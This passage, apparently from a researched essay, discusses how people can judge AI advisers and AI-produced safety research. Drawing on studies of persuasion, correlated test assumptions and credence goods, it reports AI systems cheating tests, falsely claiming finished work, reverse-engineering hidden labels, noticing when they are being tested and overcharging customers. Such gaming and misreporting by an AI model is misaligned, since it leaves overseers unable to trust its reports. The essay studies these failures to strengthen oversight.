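One of the responses outlined a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as a parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it left out well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements were like this one, with judges interpreting the rules differently rather than overlooking something. Some rules also contradicted each other. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, the judges found fault with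 all five models' responses 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the requests that divided them least. Zhang and colleagues chose hard requests, so judges probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

Judges agree more about which considerations an answer covers. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in AI models, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. Two experts who separately checked the same answers against the criteria had an agreement (kappa) of 0.75. These judges were people, not AI models, which may explain part of the difference. The criteria also deliberately leave the verdict open. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas, and both sets scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55). A judge who marked advice on the health budget with such criteria could tell careful advice from careless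 advice, but would give about equal marks to a careful case for the 1,000 and a careful case for the 60.

Models originally did rather badly on these criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write the criteria instead, as the experts had done. Three leading models covered 84–89% of what the experts had listed, and four small models covered 81–86%. Across 11 larger models, points the experts had missed outnumbered points the models had missed by more than two to one. However, many of the points the experts had missed were general advice about how to reason, and GPT-5.4, which did best on this measure, also helped to decide which points were missing.

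Zhu and Lazar also had models reword the 44% of the experts' criteria that seemed too specific. The rewording raised the average score from 71 to 89, a bigger change than the difference between the best and worst models. Zhu and Lazar accept that such criteria can't show whether the final recommendation is reasonable.

If a small model can list most of the relevant reasons in seconds, an adviser's list no longer saves the judge much work. Almost all the remaining work, for both the adviser and the judge, is weighing the reasons against each other.

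### When the adviser is more persuasive than any person

The judge may do this weighing while talking to the AI system that made the recommendation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and humans argue in text chats for one of ten positions on UK policy. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A group of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. After two four-hour sessions studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters still moved people 4.1 points less than the AI did.

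The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words a message and replied at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over them disappeared. The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people were persuaded than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

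It is therefore hard to tell a judge who has been given good reasons from one who has been given a great many claims. Both can repeat the arguments that changed their minds, and both feel they have learned something. In these experiments, inaccurate claims were as closely linked to that feeling as accurate ones. If an adviser talks a judge into a bad forecast, the outcome will eventually show it, but no outcome will show that a weight of 1.3 was a mistake. If there is no right weight, it isn't clear what the mistake would be.

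Someone can still check the adviser's factual claims without having a view on the weight. An overseer can also have the same system argue each side to a different group of judges. Suppose 70% of judges back the 60 people after hearing the case for them, and 30% do after hearing the case for the 1,000. Then about 40% of the verdicts depended on which case the judge heard. The actual share could be large, because 48% of people who had opposed the position the AI argued for supported it afterwards, compared with 24–34% when the human persuaders argued.

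Waiting before deciding may help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge who approves a budget right after the conversation decides when the effect is strongest. The fading doesn't prove the arguments were bad, since people also forget good ones.

The people in these experiments were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and officials who have to answer for a decision may be harder to persuade. But AI changed what people did as well as what they thought. In another of the experiments, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

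### What helps a judge of value trade-offs

Breaking the work into parts helps most, as long as the adviser leaves the weight to the judge. The adviser can report that the 60 come first if one of their years counts for more than 1.11 times as much, or 1.40 times with discounting, and set out the facts behind each figure instead of making a recommendation. Checking all of that takes much less work than producing it. The judge still has to choose a weight, but the adviser can't build one into the advice without the judge noticing.

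Critiques also keep judging a recommendation easier than producing it, except when judging the weight it gives one value against another. A critic can search an adviser's past recommendations for one that implies a different weight. That search might take a person days, but the judge can confirm the result in minutes. In a debate, two AI systems can settle what the trials found, but if they disagree only about the weight, the judge has nothing to look up. Debate still gives the judge claims from both sides, whereas the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no opponent. A word limit would remove some of the advantage of saying more.

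A persuasive system can change what raters approve of. Training on ratings also hides disagreement. If 60% of raters think the weight should be above 1.11 and 40% think it should be below, a system that learns to please most of them will recommend the 60 people every time, and its readers won't know that the raters were divided.

Outcomes can show whether the 60 people lived for another 15 years, but not whether those years were worth more than the ones the 1,000 people lost. A developer could train a system on easy trade-offs, where nearly everyone agrees, and rely on it to handle the close ones, but there may be no close cases with known answers to test it on.

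Asking the people affected doesn't make judging any easier, because each of them has to do the weighing too, but it can correct a weight. From 2009 NICE gave extra weight to treatments for people near the end of life. According to OHE's *NICE's severity modifier*, British studies of public preferences typically found no support for this. NICE proposed giving the extra weight to severe disease instead, because there was evidence that the public did value that, and made the change in 2022. Judges who think the weight should follow public opinion can check it against such studies, but those who think the public may be wrong about what is fair still have to do the weighing.

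At NICE's 2025 conference, health economists still disagreed about the new weight, according to Citeline's *England’s NICE To ‘Explore’ Severity Modifier Changes As Cost-Effectiveness Threshold Branded ‘Ridiculous’*.

People affected by a decision may be better at pointing out what an adviser has left out. After a public dialogue on severe disease, the recommendations to NICE included seeking out groups that research usually misses and considering how illness affects families and carers, which NICE's calculations may not fully capture. If the aim is to learn how much weight people themselves give each value, it makes sense to ask them before an AI adviser argues with them, because some of their answers may otherwise reflect the adviser's views.

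## Judging whether an AI system is safe from a body of research

Somebody has to judge whether a whole body of research shows that a powerful AI system is safe. A developer that wrongly concludes that it is may release the system and learn of the mistake too late. NICE, by contrast, could change its end-of-life weight once studies showed that the public didn't support it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgement could go badly wrong even if nobody, human or AI, is trying to mislead anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps people research the safety of the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one expert's opinion. Their argument has five premises:

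1. The assessment has to show a low risk, and it has to be calibrated, so that a stated risk of 1% really is about 1%.
2. Producing it involves tasks that are hard to check. The two most important are deciding what stand-in measures reveal about the system and combining pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.
3. Human judgement of these tasks is systematically flawed, so the assessment will contain errors that nobody notices, whether people do the work or AI systems trained on people's judgements.
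4. Errors in AI-generated research are likely to be harder to spot than errors in human research.
5. In most fields later work exposes such errors, but here the developer may release the system first.

If all five premises hold, a developer could be confident that a dangerous system is safe. The first is close to a definition, and most of the dispute is about the other four.

### Tests that stand in for the real thing

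Nobody can observe directly whether an advanced AI system is scheming, so researchers test whether it answers honestly, examine its internal workings, or try out methods on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much a good result shows about the real system. The heart drugs encainide and flecainide did well on a stand-in measure, the suppression of irregular heartbeats, but a trial later found that they increased deaths. Safety researchers have no comparable way to check directly for scheming.

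In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Griffin explains why an equivalent trial may be impossible here. Feedback that is both direct and safe is often hard to get. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may not show what it does in a body. Research on making AI more capable largely escapes this problem. It is hard to tell whether a research idea is good by reading it, but a developer can try it and see whether the model scores better on benchmarks, and a bad idea only wastes money. The direct test of research on making superintelligent AI safe would be to release such a system and see whether there is a catastrophe.

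Griffin claims only that the feedback from capabilities research is safe to collect, not that automating the research is safe. If safety research has no feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct, AI may speed it up less than it speeds up capabilities research. Safety research could then fall behind even if the safety problem is solvable.

Stand-in measures can also fail when a model recognises that it is being tested. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic traced much of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5 to a training dataset. After the researchers removed the dataset, the model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models during 2025. That is encouraging, but his team estimated the effect of test awareness by reading the model's internal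 signals, which is another stand-in measure.

### Ten passed tests that share an assumption

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is secretly misaligned. Researchers run ten tests. A safe system passes each with probability 0.9 and a misaligned one with probability 0.3, and this system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance that it is misaligned:

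0.2 × 0.3¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.000004

If the tests are independent, a system that passes all ten has about a 4 in a million chance of being misaligned. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false a misaligned system passes as often as a safe one. A misaligned system's chance of passing all ten is then 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 3.5%, instead of 6 in a million. Replacing 0.3¹⁰ with this figure raises the chance that the system is misaligned to 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times as high as before. The only mistake behind the lower estimate was treating the tests as independent.

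| What the judge believes about the tests | Chance of misalignment after ten passes |
|---|---|
| All ten are independent | 0.0004% |
| One shared assumption, 10% likely to be false | 2.4% |
| The same, but a misaligned system then passes every test | 6.7% |
| One shared assumption, 1% likely to be false | 0.25% |
| Two groups of five, each with its own assumption, 10% likely to be false | 0.27% |

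After five passes, more tests of the same kind barely reduce the risk, which is 2.5% at that point and would still be 2.4% after a thousand. Examining the assumption, or finding tests that rely on a different one, helps much more. But the benefit of using the two groups in the last row depends on the judge being right that their assumptions fail separately.

A small risk also builds up if developers repeat the process. If each of five generations had a 2.4% chance of being misaligned despite passing its tests, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be about 12%.

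Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Papers can also share a dataset, a method or the AI model that wrote them. Some of these links are easy to find, but others may appear suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's co-authors, has a similar worry. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, there is some reason to expect that current safety techniques could all fail at the same time, for the same basic reasons.

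A judge could have an AI system pick the few most important papers. The judge would then have fewer links to consider, but would have to trust the system's choice.

### Are AI researchers' errors harder to spot?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think so. Because of optimisation pressure, the errors that survive are the ones people tend to miss. Some errors will be unlike human ones. For example, an AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that this is a test. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, and a reviewer may not look for it. Copies of one model also share weights and training data, so their mistakes are more correlated than those of separate human teams. AI systems produce far more research than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. And some solutions may rest on arguments that no person can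 follow.

The evidence so far is mostly about errors that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are currently fairly easy to find. Their claim is about harder tasks, where reviewers might find few errors either because the work was good or because they missed them.

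Research done by AI agents is also easier to judge in some ways. An agent's log can record every failed attempt, while human researchers rarely publish theirs. A judge can rerun the same agent on the same question, or plant errors in its papers to see whether the review process finds them. So the fourth premise is plausible but unproven, and it could be true of interpreting results but false of code.

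### The case for automating what can be measured

Leike agrees that hard fuzzy tasks are a weak point, but argues in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers have already made much of the field measurable. In automated audits, one AI system puts a production model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another grades its behaviour. Automated red teaming measures progress on keeping an untrusted model under control. In other areas, Leike suggests that researchers could write a list of criteria, let AI systems optimise for it, and rewrite it whenever the systems find a way to cheat.

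He also thinks the goal is closer than it sounds, because people only have to build a system that is as good as they are at this research and that they trust to do it well. They don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, and they can still read and understand the work of a system at their own level. He thinks research taste is only a small part of the job.

Jacob Pfau, another of Bowkis's co-authors, replied that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model or a few closely related ones do the research, that correction stops working. Leike agreed this was a worry. He expects a period when AI does more and more of the research but people still evaluate the important results, so they can notice shared errors and instruct the models to avoid them. That would work for errors people can recognise, but Pfau was mainly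 worried about subtle ones.

Pfau had also raised the objection about the small judgement calls in research. Leike answered that most of them don't matter much. He also addressed the concern that models would have to generalise beyond human judgement, replying that a human-level researcher needs little of that because developers can collect training data from human researchers. Pfau still feared that models would become too good in ways that nobody can follow. A model that reads and writes many papers' worth of research every week might, like senior scientists, develop a sense of what is promising that it can't explain. People would then have to let that sense guide the research or give up much of the speed. Pfau and Leike left this unresolved.

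Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, they only need to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, they also have to interpret results, but they can keep correcting their interpretations with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Much safety research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He classes developing threat models and overall strategies as conceptual. He considers even a safety case for the first trusted AI researcher partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the different results into one estimate of the risk.

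He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve judgement of the rest. AI researchers could, for instance, plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and test whether an oversight scheme helps those people find them. They could also simulate a small civilisation, ask people to forecast what happens in it, and then run the simulation to score the forecasts. Such experiments would show which schemes work when somebody knows the answer. Concluding that the same schemes work on a real safety assessment would be a further inference, though many varied successes would make it more reasonable.

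Carlsmith also points out that a developer can try again if flattery or cheating by an AI system spoils a capabilities experiment, but may not get a second attempt if a safety case has the same kind of flaw.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers did

In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic tested how far AI can automate the measurable part. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in weak-to-strong generalisation. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

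(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

The best score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels instead of the weak model's. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000.

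Wen and colleagues let the agents submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so the 0.97 partly reflects fitting to the test. Results on new data are a better guide to how well the methods work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. The second-best worked on maths but made coding worse. Training Claude Sonnet 4 with one of the top methods gave no significant improvement.

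The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Others worked out hidden labels by changing a single answer, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had the correct labels to check against.

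*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the second experiment, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as flattery and deception. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods and trained a model with each method for about half an hour. Each method was scored on three to five benchmarks and got zero unless it improved all of them. The best methods also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which fits the earlier arithmetic about tests that share an assumption.

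After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the people had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out both problems.

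Their blog post on the same work, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives more detail on side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made a model less capable, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. In an early study, they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released version. A monitor run afterward found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods from the main experiment, but nobody knows how many cases it missed.

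These tasks were much easier to judge than to do because people had already built the answer keys. Wen and colleagues had correct labels, and Chen and colleagues had benchmarks that they checked by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each. Once a key exists, a computer can score another method quickly. The methods were also understandable, and Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time verifying them than they would have spent proposing them. They expect that to change if developers reward agents only for results and not for keeping their methods easy to follow.

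Nobody has an answer key for whether the finished system is safe. Anthropic describes the weak-to-strong problem as unusually well suited to automation, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The 65% is a stand-in measure, and a judge would still have to decide what it implies about months of real-world use. In the main experiment, Claude models surveyed the literature, proposed the methods, approved the code and graded the audits, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have passed through every stage.

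### Which schemes help with a safety assessment

Training on outcomes keeps judging easy for the parts of the research that have a trusted measure, such as reducing a known fault. It can't teach an AI system to produce good overall safety assessments, because scoring them would require waiting to see whether the assessed system causes harm, which isn't safe.

Critiques are the most useful help with the assessment itself. Finding an assumption that two papers share may take days, but once a critic names it, the judge can check both papers for it. A critic can also refute a claim of safety by producing a situation in which the system does something dangerous. As in Go, the critic shouldn't be a copy of the system whose work it judges.

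Debate and decomposition can settle many of the smaller disputes, such as whether two experiments used the same data. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using them for the whole assessment. Some parts still need hard judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the real one. Existing schemes also have no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on each other. In the ten-test example, the risk falls from 2.4% to 0.25% if the chance that the shared assumption is false is 1% instead of 10%. Debaters who disagree about that chance may have no source that settles it.

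Ratings are a poor signal here, because a system trained on them learns to write assessments that look careful. A developer could instead train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it generalises to designing better ones, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the system may learn the wrong thing.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on sets of forecasts with related outcomes, to see whether the systems can combine correlated evidence. They also propose having a system replace a large body of research with a few new experiments, chosen so that another system can predict the rest of the findings from them. People could then check those few experiments closely, with fewer links between results to model.

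Until such methods exist, a judge can ask for a list of the assumptions that several results share, and for the risk to be recalculated with each one false in turn. In the ten-test example, the recalculated risk is 20%, the same as before any testing.

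## Overseeing a specialist whose work you cannot judge

An official who has to act on a safety assessment but isn't a safety researcher is in much the same position as a car owner whose mechanic says the car needs a new cooler. The owner can't tell whether that is true, even if the car runs well afterwards, because a much cheaper gasket might have worked just as well.

Economists call such services credence goods, a name that Darby and Karni (1973) coined in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Buyers can judge clothes before they pay and wine once they drink it, but they often can't judge a credence good even after using it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use the cooler to illustrate three faults:

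- Overtreatment: the mechanic replaces the cooler when a new gasket would have been enough.
- Undertreatment: the mechanic replaces only the gasket when the cooler is broken, so it soon leaks again.
- Overcharging: the mechanic fits a gasket and charges for a cooler.

Overtreatment is harder to notice than undertreatment because an unnecessary cooler works perfectly well, whereas an undertreated problem tends to show, though the owner may blame bad luck. In the theoretical model of *Doing Less for More* (2025), dishonest experts undertreat on purpose because customers whose problems come back pay them twice.

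### What undercover customers found

Researchers measure these faults by sending experts a customer whose needs the researchers already know. In a 2012 study, Henry Schneider had undercover customers take a test car to garages. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, more than half of the repairs the garages carried out were unnecessary, and undertreatment was also widespread.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient to 180 Swiss dentists. According to The Journalist's Resource, he was a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray and a superficial cavity, for which Swiss guidelines recommend regular brushing and another check in a year. Fifty dentists (28%) recommended treatment anyway. On standard visits, they did so less often when he appeared to have a higher social status. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to propose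 unnecessary treatment, perhaps because they had appointments to fill. The number of competing dentists nearby made no significant difference.

For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent undercover passengers on taxi rides in Athens and varied how much the passengers seemed to know. About 45% of drivers took at least a short detour, and 11% overcharged. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route, and were about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill of those who seemed not to know the tariffs. The drivers apparently cheated on whatever the passenger couldn't check. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, passengers who mentioned that their employer would pay were about 13% more likely to pay too much.

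Not all of this is fraud. A dentist may sincerely believe in filling cavities early, and a mechanic may misread the symptoms. The remedy depends on the cause, because better incentives don't help an expert who is honestly mistaken.

### What it is worth to be able to judge

One way to estimate the value of being able to judge a specialist's work is to compare customers who can with customers who can't. In 2008 Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared homes that estate agents in the Chicago area sold for clients with homes that agents sold for themselves. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than similar homes they sold for clients and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

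The agents' pay explains why they might hurry a client. Suppose a home is worth $300,000 and the agent keeps 1.5% of the price. Waiting for an offer 3.7% higher would bring in another $11,100, but the agent would get only about $167 of it. The agent therefore has good reason to recommend the early offer, and the client can't tell that a better one is likely.

In 2016 Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi compared doctors who were giving birth with similar mothers who weren't doctors. The doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean, and only about a quarter of the difference came from their choosing different hospitals and obstetricians. Obstetricians' financial incentives to perform caesareans strongly affected the treatment other mothers received but hardly affected the treatment of mothers who were doctors.

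The childbirth study is better evidence about judging an expert's work. An agent selling their own home knows the market and keeps the whole gain, so the 3.7% reflects both knowledge and incentives. Agents' homes may also be better kept in ways the data don't record. A doctor giving birth still depends on another doctor, whose incentives are the same as with any patient, but she can recognise a poor reason for an operation. This ability seems to matter most when the expert's incentives are bad. She doesn't have to perform the operation herself, so judging it takes her little effort, but only because she has already spent years in training.

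The evidence on informed patients is mixed, though. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two other studies of patients who were doctors or had doctors in the family, and both found only limited effects.

### The second opinion

Most patients can't become doctors, but they can ask another one. Suppose each expert gets a yes-or-no question, such as whether the cooler needs replacing, wrong with probability p = 0.3. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability

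p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.8, this is 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.21, or about 26%, which is not much better than one expert's 30%.

| Correlation of mistakes | Both wrong | First expert's mistakes that the second catches | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 14% | 28% |

If the experts are independent and agree, the customer's risk of following bad advice falls from 30% to 16%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 28%, so the customer learns very little by paying for a second opinion. The experts also disagree in only 8% of cases, compared with 42% if they are independent, so the customer rarely gets a warning.

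Two experts can make the same mistake because they share the same training or financial incentive. Two dentists with empty appointment books, for example, may both decide to fill a harmless cavity. A second opinion is therefore useful when it comes from an expert who doesn't know the first one's verdict and can't profit from the treatment. If the two disagree, the customer still has to choose between them or pay for a third opinion.

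### Separating advice from work

An expert has less reason to overtreat if someone else provides the treatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study of US Medicare records in which doctors ordered many more MRI scans after they bought a scanner and could bill for using it. In a study from India, life-insurance agents tended to recommend products that paid them high commissions, and recommended a suitable one in as few as 5% of cases.

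Separating diagnosis from repair works only if someone else can act on the diagnosis. A mechanic may have to take an engine apart to find the fault, and by then repairing it takes little extra work, whereas a separate repairer would charge for taking it apart again. The separation also stops working if the repairer pays the diagnoser for referrals.

### Checking the expert's incentives instead of the work

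A customer who can't judge the work may still be able to judge whether the expert has a reason to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, showed how this could work in theory. They and Matthias Sutter later turned the problem into a laboratory game in which four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and gains 10 if an expert solves it. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only the small problem, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A customer who stays away gets 1.6.

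With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. This solves the customer's problem half the time, so at a price of P the customer expects 5 − P, which is below 1.6 if P is more than 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, so competition pushes the price to 3. The expert earns 1 and the customer earns 2 on average.

Now suppose the customer can see which treatment the expert gave, but not whether it was the right one. The expert can charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. The profit is 1 either way, so the expert has no reason to choose the wrong treatment, and the customer's average gain rises to 10 − 5 = 5. The customer only has to compare the two profit margins, which takes no knowledge of coolers or gaskets.

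Liability achieves the same in theory. If the expert must solve the problem, the market settles on a single price of 5, and the customer again gains 5. But someone has to prove that the expert failed, and Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, note that proving fraud or negligence is often impossible. Liability also directly prevents only undertreatment, because a driver whose unnecessary cooler works well has no failure to prove.

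### Reputation

Reputation depends on customers recognising good work, which they can't do here. In Schneider's garage study, undercover customers who seemed likely to come back didn't get significantly better service than those who seemed to be passing through.

Customers may also reward a favorable result rather than an accurate one. According to *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, drivers in California were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car in an emissions inspection than to one that had failed it. A firm that passed dirty cars could therefore gain a good reputation among its customers.

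Reputation can still help. Rasch and Waibel used tests by the German Automobile Association and found that garages with little concern for their reputation had a stronger incentive to overcharge. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, a field experiment on computer repairs, found that online ratings improved outcomes, while customers' attempts to diagnose the fault themselves did not. However, when customers can compare prices but not quality, experts compete on price. In a laboratory experiment, *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) found significantly more fraud under price competition than under fixed prices.

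### An expert on your own side

People with a doctor in the family are much less likely to have surgery, according to a 1993 study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite. A relative who is a doctor knows enough to question the surgeon and earns nothing from the operation. Few people have such a relative, but many can now ask a chatbot about a surgeon's advice.

Chen and colleagues ran a randomised trial covering over 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Some patients were given access to an AI chatbot before their appointment, though only 17% of them used it. Access lowered the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share including diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Total spending didn't change.

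The changes matched the chatbot's advice. It attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of lawsuits. A patient harmed by a recommended drug might sue, whereas the patient and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. If Chen and colleagues are right, the patient's own expert was also biased, because its developers feared liability for one kind of mistake and not the other.

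Chen and colleagues don't claim that the patients were better off, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary. Doctors who emphasised their own authority hardly changed what they did, so a patient's adviser has little effect unless the doctor listens. Patients with the chatbot were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

### Paying only for what can be measured

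Paying an expert for only the part of their work that a customer can measure can lead them to neglect the rest, as Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991. Suppose a teacher divides her week between exam practice, which raises test scores, and encouraging curiosity, which nobody measures. On a flat salary, she has no financial reason to neglect either. If the school starts to pay for test scores, an hour of exam practice earns her money and an hour spent on curiosity doesn't, so she will move hours to exam practice until the last hour of each is worth the same to her. If the bonus is large enough, she will spend no time on curiosity. A flat salary can therefore be the better contract even if the school can measure test scores perfectly and for free.

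*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) describes a simulation of hospitals. When incentives were set to balance profit and quality, the visible quality measure improved while the hospitals delayed complicated patients far more than simple ones (0.290 against 0.010). The correlation between the measure and patients' true health was already −0.45 without a bonus pool, and it fell to −0.84 with the largest one. The figures depend on how the simulation was designed, but their direction matches what Holmström and Milgrom predicted.

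This limits how much it can help to check the easy parts of an expert's work. An AI developer paid for passing ten safety tests may build a system that passes them but put less effort into whatever the tests don't cover.

### AI systems as the experts

Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1 play both expert and customer in the laboratory game. In a single round without rules, customers stayed away unless the researchers had told the experts to maximise both sides' total payoff. When a liability rule required experts to solve the problem, every customer took part. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part even without liability, but experts given no goal continued to cheat. The table shows how often experts undertreated, alongside results for people from the earlier laboratory experiment.

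| What customers could do | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither see the treatment nor recognise the expert | 73% | 99.8% | 1.7% |
| Recognise the expert | 64% | 86.7% | 4.6% |
| See the treatment | 53% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Both | 36% | 99.4% | 2.3% |

Human experts were considerably more honest when customers could see the treatment and recognise the expert. Together, these conditions made no real difference to GPT-5.1 when it had no stated goal, partly because the AI customers chose mainly by price and kept going back to experts who had cheated them. The experts that aimed for fairness rarely undertreated anyone, but they often gave the expensive treatment to customers who didn't need it.

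Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a single-round version in which real people were the customers and some of the experts were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model. Without rules, 66% of customers approached a human expert, compared with 44–50% for an AI expert. When a rule required the expert to solve the problem, about 78% approached either kind.

Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal. When customers couldn't see the goal, 53% chose an AI expert that aimed for its owner's profit, probably because it charged less. When they could see the goal, 11% did, and most chose one that aimed for the best total result. The market then achieved 74% of the possible gains, up from 52%.

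A human mechanic can't show customers a written copy of his motives, so this remedy may work better for AI than for people. But Erlei guaranteed that the goal customers saw was the one in use. Instructions also don't fully determine what a model does. In Erlei's simulations, the copy instructed to care only about fairness still undertreated about half the time when customers could see the treatment. Training can also give an AI system tendencies that nobody wrote down.

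### Which remedies carry over to AI

Getting a second opinion works less well with AI models than with human specialists. Copies of one model share many of their mistakes, and the mistakes of different companies' models are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 for people in earlier research. Some of this correlation arises because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors,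 so the problem may get worse as models improve.

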